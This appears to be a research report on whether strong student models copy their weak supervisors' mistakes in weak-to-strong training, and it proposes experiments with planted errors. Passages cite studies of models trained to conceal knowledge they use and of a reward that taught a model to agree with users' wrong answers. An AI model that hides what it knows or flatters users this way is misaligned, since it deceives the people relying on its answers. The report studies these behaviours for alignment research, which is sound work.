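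The chain seems to have passed on both the pirate voice and the poor content. We would expect this if both are easy to learn, since nothing in the chain's training separates the voice the developer wants from the poor content. Rewriting does better because the strong model supplies the facts itself and takes only the style from its supervisor.

However, a student can get a low content score without repeating its supervisor's mistakes. After direct training on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo could no longer handle a request for words that rhyme with "instruct". It replied in pirate style that it would be "instructin' ye" and offered no rhymes. The student had apparently copied Falcon's carelessness rather than a specific wrong answer, so a count of matching mistakes would miss this fault.

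*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) grouped chains with direct training on weak labels. It proved that, under its assumptions, rewriting the labels also leaves an error that more data can't remove. The strong model has to infer the intended style or skill from flawed examples, and it sometimes infers the wrong one.

### Retraining a student on its own labels

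EleutherAI had students relabel their own training data, which was in effect a chain in which the model stayed the same size. The experiment ran for two rounds, each with a fresh copy of the student.

The reasoning was that the first copy might label the training examples more accurately than its supervisor. If so, even a second copy that imitates those labels perfectly does no worse than the first. The procedure should therefore limit how much of the original supervisor's error the final copy can learn.

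Neither round consistently helped, perhaps partly because the first copy relabelled examples it had already trained on, so it may have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes from memory. It would have repeated the mistakes it had learned as general rules even on fresh examples.

EleutherAI also considered the possibility that, after many rounds, the student might settle on the function it learns most easily, even if that function is unrelated to the task. Repetition would help if that function is the truth, but would strengthen the mistake if it is a simple rule that happens to match many of the labels.

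### Filtering the labels between steps

The newest of these chains removes doubtful labels before each model trains. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether a label is correct. The student trains only on the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor on chess puzzles, 95% of the labels that passed this filter were correct.

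Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used each trained student as the next supervisor. They report that the gains compounded at each step and that the filtered chain did better than direct training as students got larger, which agrees with the 2023 result on chess.

This chain has an advantage over the earlier ones because its filter learns from correctly labelled examples. For chess, those examples came from the same kind of puzzles that the student had to solve. On factual questions, a filter trained on one benchmark also worked on others, so the correct labels don't have to come from the target task.

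Filtering could stop easy mistakes from surviving every step if the supervisor's activations distinguish them from correct answers. Wrong labels whose activations resemble those of correct ones would still pass the filter and spread through the chain. An older kind of filter, which keeps only labels on which two weak models agree, similarly misses mistakes that both models make. In single-step tests on factual questions, students trained on labels kept by this older filter were more accurate than students trained on randomly chosen labels in five of eight settings, but less accurate in the three with the largest Qwen students. These comparisons didn't measure how often students copied mistakes.

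### Following mistakes to the last student

None of these chain experiments traces the first supervisor's individual mistakes to the last student, so their results don't establish whether chains reduce copying. The chess chain may have worked because intermediate models corrected the first supervisor's mistakes. Or it may have left most of those mistakes in place and helped the student on puzzles where direct training would have added new ones.

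To tell these apart, researchers would need every model's answers to the same test questions. They would also need answers from two more copies of the last student: one trained directly by the first supervisor, and a baseline copy trained on the correct answers. Planting an error would make it easier to follow one mistake through the chain.

Testing whether a chain passes on errors also requires the intermediate models' answers. A mistake can disappear at one step and return at the next because the larger model was likely to make it anyway. If only the first and last models' answers were compared, the chain would appear to have passed the mistake from the first model to the last.

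## What experiment would separate learning the truth from tracking a better supervisor?

A stronger supervisor should make its student more accurate whether the student learns the truth or only tracks the supervisor, so the experiment has to measure something that differs between the two cases.

| | If the student learns the truth | If the student tracks the strengthened supervisor |
|---|---|---|
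| Repeat rate | Falls towards the truth-trained student's rate on the same items | Stays high and may rise |
| Excess copying | Close to zero | Well above zero |
| Effect of more labels from the same supervisor | Excess copying stays close to zero | Excess copying grows |
| Items on which the truth, the original supervisor and the strengthened supervisor all differ | Mostly the correct answer | Mostly the strengthened supervisor's wrong answer |

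Most real students will probably land somewhere between the two columns, so the experiment should measure how close they come to each.

The bottom row needs questions with at least three possible answers, because when two supervisors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is. The original supervisor answers Sydney, a committee of supervisors answers Melbourne, and the student has trained on the committee's labels for other questions. If the student answers Canberra, it has the truth, and if it answers Melbourne, it may have copied the committee. Neither hypothesis predicts Sydney, so the rate of such answers roughly shows how often a student picks a tempting wrong answer that its labels didn't teach. Even a student trained on correct labels will sometimes answer Melbourne, and the experimenters need to subtract those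 cases.

A student given unlimited labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly, as Burns and colleagues expected, only if it could represent everything its supervisor does. In the theory of Liu and colleagues it can't, so it can keep its advantage however many labels it sees. A student that tracks its supervisor should therefore copy more as the labels increase, until it reaches the limit of what it can represent. Training students on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels would show whether excess copying rises or stays flat.

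### Supervisors with equal accuracy

The student of an ensemble may copy fewer errors only because the ensemble makes fewer. A fair comparison needs a single supervisor that is just as accurate on the questions it labels for the student. A model of the same size trained on more data is a better match than a larger model, which may make different kinds of mistakes. Both students should see the same number of labels, train for the same number of steps, and receive the same type of label, either single answers or probabilities. If the ensemble's student still shows less excess copying, supervisor accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference.

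Training on labels with random errors shows how much harm comes from the number of wrong labels alone. The experimenters start with correct labels and replace a random selection with random wrong answers until the labels are as accurate as the ensemble's. No student can predict these errors on new questions, so excess copying should be zero apart from chance. A clear excess would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. If a student trained on the randomly changed labels reaches 80% accuracy and the ensemble's student reaches only 75%, the pattern of the ensemble's mistakes probably explains the five-point gap.

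### The same test items for every student

Strengthening a supervisor tends to remove its easier mistakes. If each student's repeat rate is measured only on its own supervisor's mistakes, the strengthened supervisor's student is tested on harder questions.

Using a fixed set of items avoids this. For example, the original supervisor might get 300 items wrong and the strengthened one 200, with both giving the same wrong answer on 150. Those 150 items give the fairest comparison of the two students because strengthening did not change the supervisor's answers on them. If the original supervisor's student repeats 105 of those mistakes and the other student repeats 60, strengthening has changed how the student treats the remaining errors. If both repeat about 105, any reduction in copying elsewhere came from removing supervisor errors.

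The experimenters should choose these items using only the supervisors' answers, before looking at any student's answers. Otherwise, they might pick a set that happens to favour one student.

### Swapping the supervisors

Excess copying is measured against a student that saw only correct labels. But flawed labels can also make a student worse in general, for example by making it less sure of everything, and the extra mistakes may match the supervisor's by chance. A swap test instead compares two students that both learned from flawed labels, to see whether supervisor A's student makes A's mistakes more often than supervisor B's student does.

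Imagine 400 questions that A and B both get wrong, but with different wrong answers.

| Student trained by | Gives A's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 180 (45%) |
| Supervisor B | 72 (18%) |
| Correct labels | 60 (15%) |

Excess copying is 30 points, while the swap test gives 27. The other 3 points may come from flawed labels making the student worse in general. The test should also run in the opposite direction, with B's mistakes, in case one supervisor is easier to copy.

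Questions that B gets right are less suitable, because B's student may have learned the correct answer to similar questions from B's labels. The gap between the students would then reflect both what B's student learned and what A's student copied.

Experimenters could apply the test to ensembling by building two committees with no members in common and comparing their swap result with that of two single supervisors. But the test can't detect mistakes that A and B share, because both students may copy them equally. Ensembling leaves these shared mistakes in place, so experimenters would still need the comparison with a student trained on the truth.

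### A student whose job is to imitate

A student might repeat few mistakes because it prefers the truth, or because it is unable to predict the mistakes. Another copy of the same model can help to separate these explanations. The experimenters train it explicitly to predict the supervisor, with a prompt such as "What would this supervisor answer?", as many of the supervisor's answers as they can afford, and a stopping point that gives the best match on new questions. Its repeat rate serves as an approximate upper bound:

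share of possible copying = (student's repeat rate − truth-trained rate) ÷ (imitator's repeat rate − truth-trained rate)

Suppose that before the supervisor is strengthened, the three rates are 60% for the student, 20% for the truth-trained student and 80% for the imitator. The student's excess copying is then 40 points out of a possible 60, or 67%. If the rates afterwards are 70%, 30% and 75%, excess copying is still 40 points, but out of a possible 45, or 89%. The strengthened supervisor is harder to imitate, yet the student copies a larger share of what can be copied.

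The bound depends on how well the imitator is trained, and a better-trained one might match the supervisor more closely. Burns and colleagues came close to perfect imitation when they put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, which removed nearly all of the student's gain.

### Models that err on cue

Researchers usually can't tell why a supervisor made a particular mistake, but they know the cause of an error they planted. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. Bob's rules would suit an experiment with planted errors. Under these rules, a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich,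 and two sentences contradict each other if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

Bob's rules often give the correct answer, so Mallen and colleagues ran one of their main comparisons only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. Copying experiments need the same restriction. The quirky models are also a good template for the imitator described above, since one model learns to answer differently depending on whose name it sees.

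A model that gives Bob's answer may still represent the truth. The best linear probe in the study, trained only on Alice's prompts, was scored on how well it ranked true statements above false ones. When applied to Bob's prompts, it closed 89% of the gap in that score between untruthful and truthful contexts. On questions harder than those used to train it, it closed 75%.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to deny knowledge that they use. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing her gender when asked. The most effective way to draw out such knowledge was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. Tests like these could show whether a student that copies an error no longer knows the correct answer or just doesn't give it. The repeat rate would still be needed, because people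 who use the student get the answers it gives, even if it knows better ones.

### When the planted rule doesn't take

Some wrong rules are hard to teach a model. Mallen and colleagues found that models struggled to learn the wrong labels about capitals and authors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a follow-up with newer models, excluded two datasets for Mistral 7B and three for Llama 3.1 8B because the models never learned to treat Bob's questions differently. A student that doesn't follow such a rule may have found it too hard to learn, so the result doesn't show that the student prefers the truth.

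An experiment that tests the student at only one point in training could also mistake a student that hasn't finished learning to imitate its supervisor for one that has learned the truth. Johnston and colleagues often saw a model learn the correct answers first and Bob's rule later, the same order that students of real weak models often follow. On some datasets, the loss on held-out questions rose substantially before the model had learned the rule, so stopping at the lowest loss left the rule unlearned.

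Their study also found two shortcuts. In the original datasets, every correct example included the name Alice, so a detector could tell normal answers from faulty ones by recognising the name. Replacing the two names with 16 names of each kind made detection harder on most datasets. In the science dataset, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so a model could get nearly all the easy questions right by always saying "true". A planted-error experiment should therefore vary the wording of its cues and balance the correct answers.

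Two experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* show why the student's behaviour before training matters. In one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and the reward favoured agreement even when the user was wrong. The false-agreement rate was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after ordinary training, so the flawed reward added almost nothing to the model's existing habit. Describing the evaluator's weakness during training, and describing a strict evaluator afterwards, cut the rate to 21.6%. Most of that improvement therefore came from reducing the old habit, so it provides little evidence about copying from the feedback.

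The other experiment deliberately trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, and the model's even-handedness fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. When training included correct descriptions of each article's slant, it fell only to 64.8%, so the descriptions prevented nearly half of the drop. Shuffled descriptions, which no longer matched the articles, gave 49.4%, so the extra text alone wasn't what helped. The model that graded the results came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

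These descriptions also allow another simple test, which changes only the named evaluator. A student that had learned only to add would give the same answer whichever evaluator was named. In the addition experiment, the model agreed with wrong sums more often when the description suggested a more permissive evaluator.

### One rule, ten supervisors

A full planted-error experiment could use addition questions with four answer choices. For 347 + 128, the choices might be 475 (correct), 575 (first digit one too high), 474 and 485. The planted rule is to choose the answer whose first digit is too high whenever the second number ends in 8. Questions that meet this condition, called trigger questions, make up about a tenth of the total.

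1. Finetune ten copies of a small model on different samples of correctly answered sums. Then give the rule to one, five or all ten of them by retraining them on labels that follow it. Keep another set of ten without the rule as a baseline.
2. Check the planting. Supervisors with the rule should follow it on nearly all new trigger questions, and the others should rarely choose the same wrong answers. Train one student on a single supervisor with the rule to confirm that the student can learn it.
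3. Have the ten supervisors label a fresh set of sums, and combine their labels in two ways, by majority vote and by averaging their probabilities.
4. Train several students on each set of combined labels, and others of the same model on correct labels. Save their answers at several points in training.
5. Test every student on new trigger questions. Record how much probability it gives to the planted answer and subtract the figure for the truth-trained students.

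Each hypothesis then predicts a curve as more supervisors on the committee have the rule. The table assumes that supervisors with the rule always follow it, and that the rest are right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes that never match the planted answer. It also assumes that each supervisor puts all its probability on one answer and that tied votes are broken at random. Committees with four and six affected members add points to the curve near the tie.

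| Supervisors with the rule | Student that simulates voted labels | Student that simulates averaged labels | Student that has learned to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 7% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

*Average probability of the planted answer on trigger questions*

The simulating student's curve is nearly a step with voting and a straight line with averaging. When five supervisors give the planted answer, it wins the vote 70% of the time rather than half, because the vote is tied only when the other five are all right, which happens 59% of the time. The curve for the student that has learned to add stays at the bottom in both cases.

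If only one supervisor in the ensemble is affected, the experiment hardly separates the two hypotheses. Voting removes that supervisor's rule from the labels, so neither a student that learns the truth nor one that simulates the supervisor could copy it. Averaging leaves 10% of the weight on the rule's wrong answer. A simulating student should reproduce that 10%, but its most likely answer will still be correct.

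The test is much better with five affected supervisors than with all ten, because the labels then contain plenty of evidence both for and against the rule. When all ten have the rule, no label on a trigger question contradicts it, so only the student's earlier knowledge of addition could lead it to answer correctly. A student that still adds correctly has clearly learned more than its supervisors taught it, but one that follows the rule may have taken it as part of the task.

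None of this shows whether a committee is harder to imitate than one supervisor. Testing that requires a single supervisor that follows the rule on a random 70% of trigger questions and matches the committee's accuracy on other questions. If its student gives the planted answer more often than the tied committee's student, combining supervisors has reduced copying without removing planted errors from the labels. Repeating the experiment with a more complicated rule would show whether the result depends on the rule being easy to learn. Giving each supervisor a different rule would test how well the committee removes individual errors.

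### Votes against averages

Majority voting and averaging can look the same if the experimenters record only the student's top answer. With five affected supervisors, the averaged label gives the planted answer 50% and the correct one about 45%, so a simulating student picks the planted answer on every trigger question. A student trained on the voted labels does the same, because 70% of those labels are wrong. The step and the straight line appear only in the student's probabilities.

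Voting and averaging differ most in how they treat a minority of supervisors. With seven affected supervisors, the voted labels are wrong on every trigger question, while the averaged labels still give the correct answer about 27% probability. A student that can already add might use that information, so averaging could lead to less copying even when the committee's top answer is the same.

Averaging also lets confident supervisors outweigh hesitant ones. On a two-answer question, if six supervisors give "yes" a 55% probability and four give it 5%, the majority vote is "yes" but the average probability of "yes" is 35%. Experimenters could train a third student on just the top answer from each average to find out whether the combined answer or the extra detail in the probabilities matters.

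### How many mistakes the test needs

A repeat rate of 60% measured on 600 supervisor errors has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 600) = 0.02

or two points. If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of items, finding 600 errors takes a test of 2,000 items. Sang and colleagues' science test was that large, and their 17 bagged GPT2-smalls got about 622 items wrong, so the saved answers would have been enough to measure a repeat rate this precisely.

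Comparing two students requires more data. If both repeat about 60% of 600 supervisor errors and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their rates is about 2.8 percentage points. The standard error is smaller if the students tend to repeat the same errors. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points requires about 1,500 supervisor errors, or 7,500 test items if the supervisor is wrong on 20% of them.

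Stronger supervisors make this harder because they make fewer errors to count. In the worked example at the start of the report, the repeat rate rose from 60% of 300 errors to 70% of 200. The standard error of that rise is about 4.3 points, so even a 10-point change would be only moderately convincing. Items with three different answers are even rarer. If they make up 2% of the test, a test of 10,000 items has only 200.

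More items can't compensate for differences between training runs. If the repeat rate varies by 3 points (one standard deviation) from run to run, comparing one run of each student gives a standard error of at least 4.2 points. Five runs of each reduce that minimum to 1.9. The addition experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* had nine runs per condition, and with the evaluator descriptions the false-agreement rate varied by 15.8 points. The model learned to follow the description in six runs and kept the old habit in three, so the average of 21.6% describes neither group well.

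### Two worlds that look the same

All these tests need an answer key for at least some of the questions. Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can replace it. Their proof extends their earlier example of a student that drops part of its supervisor's answer.

Every question has three attributes, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student's input includes u and z but not v. The first supervisor answers 2u + z + v, and the second answers −2u + z − v. The truth is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. The worlds differ only in the truth, so the questions, the supervisors' answers and any student trained on those answers are the same in both.

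The student trained on a weighted average of the two supervisors has these squared errors:

| Weight on the first and second supervisor | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 and 3/8 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 and 5/8 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The best weights in one world are the reverse of the best weights in the other. Without correct labels, every method has an expected error at least 0.25 above the best possible in at least one world, and equal weights never exceed that gap. Every method for deciding without those labels whether a student has beaten its supervisor is also wrong at least half the time in at least one world.

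The number of correct labels needed may be modest. For choosing weights, Li and Cai show that the expected loss falls in proportion to d ÷ n, where n is the number of correct labels and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. With ten supervisors, d is at most nine, however many features the student has. They also simulated how many correct labels it takes to have a 90% probability of correctly determining, for all supervisors at once, whether each one's student would outperform it. About 100 were enough when the student dropped the same part of every supervisor's answers, even with 256 supervisors. When the dropped parts were unrelated, the number rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256.

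Like the rest of their results, these figures are at best a rough guide for finetuned language models. A random sample of correct labels can also miss rare errors. If a planted rule affects 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 correctly labeled questions has a 37% chance of including none that the rule affects. Checking only questions on which the supervisors disagree wouldn't solve this, because a rule that they all follow produces no disagreement.

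### Students that can predict people

Even a well-run test with small models as supervisors may underestimate how much future students will copy from human supervisors, because a model trained on human writing can probably imitate people more easily than it can imitate small models. Burns and colleagues call this problem "imitation saliency".

Current models don't predict individual people's mistakes well unless they are trained to. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) compared real learners with simulated ones. On one dataset, the weakest third of the real students got 74% of questions right and the strongest third got 93%. A model asked to play each student scored 50% for every group, while a trained simulator scored 74% and 92%. In tutoring dialogues from two datasets, the trained simulator reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of the learners' errors, which was 1.8 and 5.1 times the rate of the best alternative.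 An error counted as reproduced only when three labels for its structure matched.

Learners in a lesson differ from adults who label data, and the simulator was trained to imitate the learners. Still, the results suggest that a model can become much better at predicting human errors without the people changing. The imitator's repeat rate shows how much copying a student could have done. If the imitator in an experiment predicts 40% of its supervisor's mistakes, the experiment is weak evidence about a future model that could predict 90% of a person's.

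Experimenters could vary this ability directly by first training the student on the supervisor's answers to unrelated questions, which would make the supervisor more familiar. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues instead made the task more familiar. They first trained the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, and PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20%. If making the supervisor more familiar led to more copying in ordinary weak-to-strong training, the low repeat rates of today's large students would be partly due to their unfamiliarity with small models. Varying the number of unrelated answers would cover the range between the usual experiments and the one that puts the verdict in the prompt.

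Learning the truth may also be easier in these experiments than it will be later. Pretraining text contains many correct sums and science answers written by people, so the student may need the labels only to bring out something it has already seen. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this by using image models pretrained on pictures without labels. AlexNet, which was 56.6% accurate, supervised two of these models, and they reached 60.7% and 64.2%, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The experiment measured only accuracy, but planting an error in AlexNet's labels would test whether the student copies it on a task whose answers it had never seen in pretraining.

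The most direct check is to use people as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade schoolchildren supervise the strongest models on questions whose answers adults know. Ten children could label the questions alone, as a committee, and with an AI assistant, and the same student model could train on each set of labels. The children would make human mistakes, which a language model has had far more opportunity to learn than GPT-2's mistakes.
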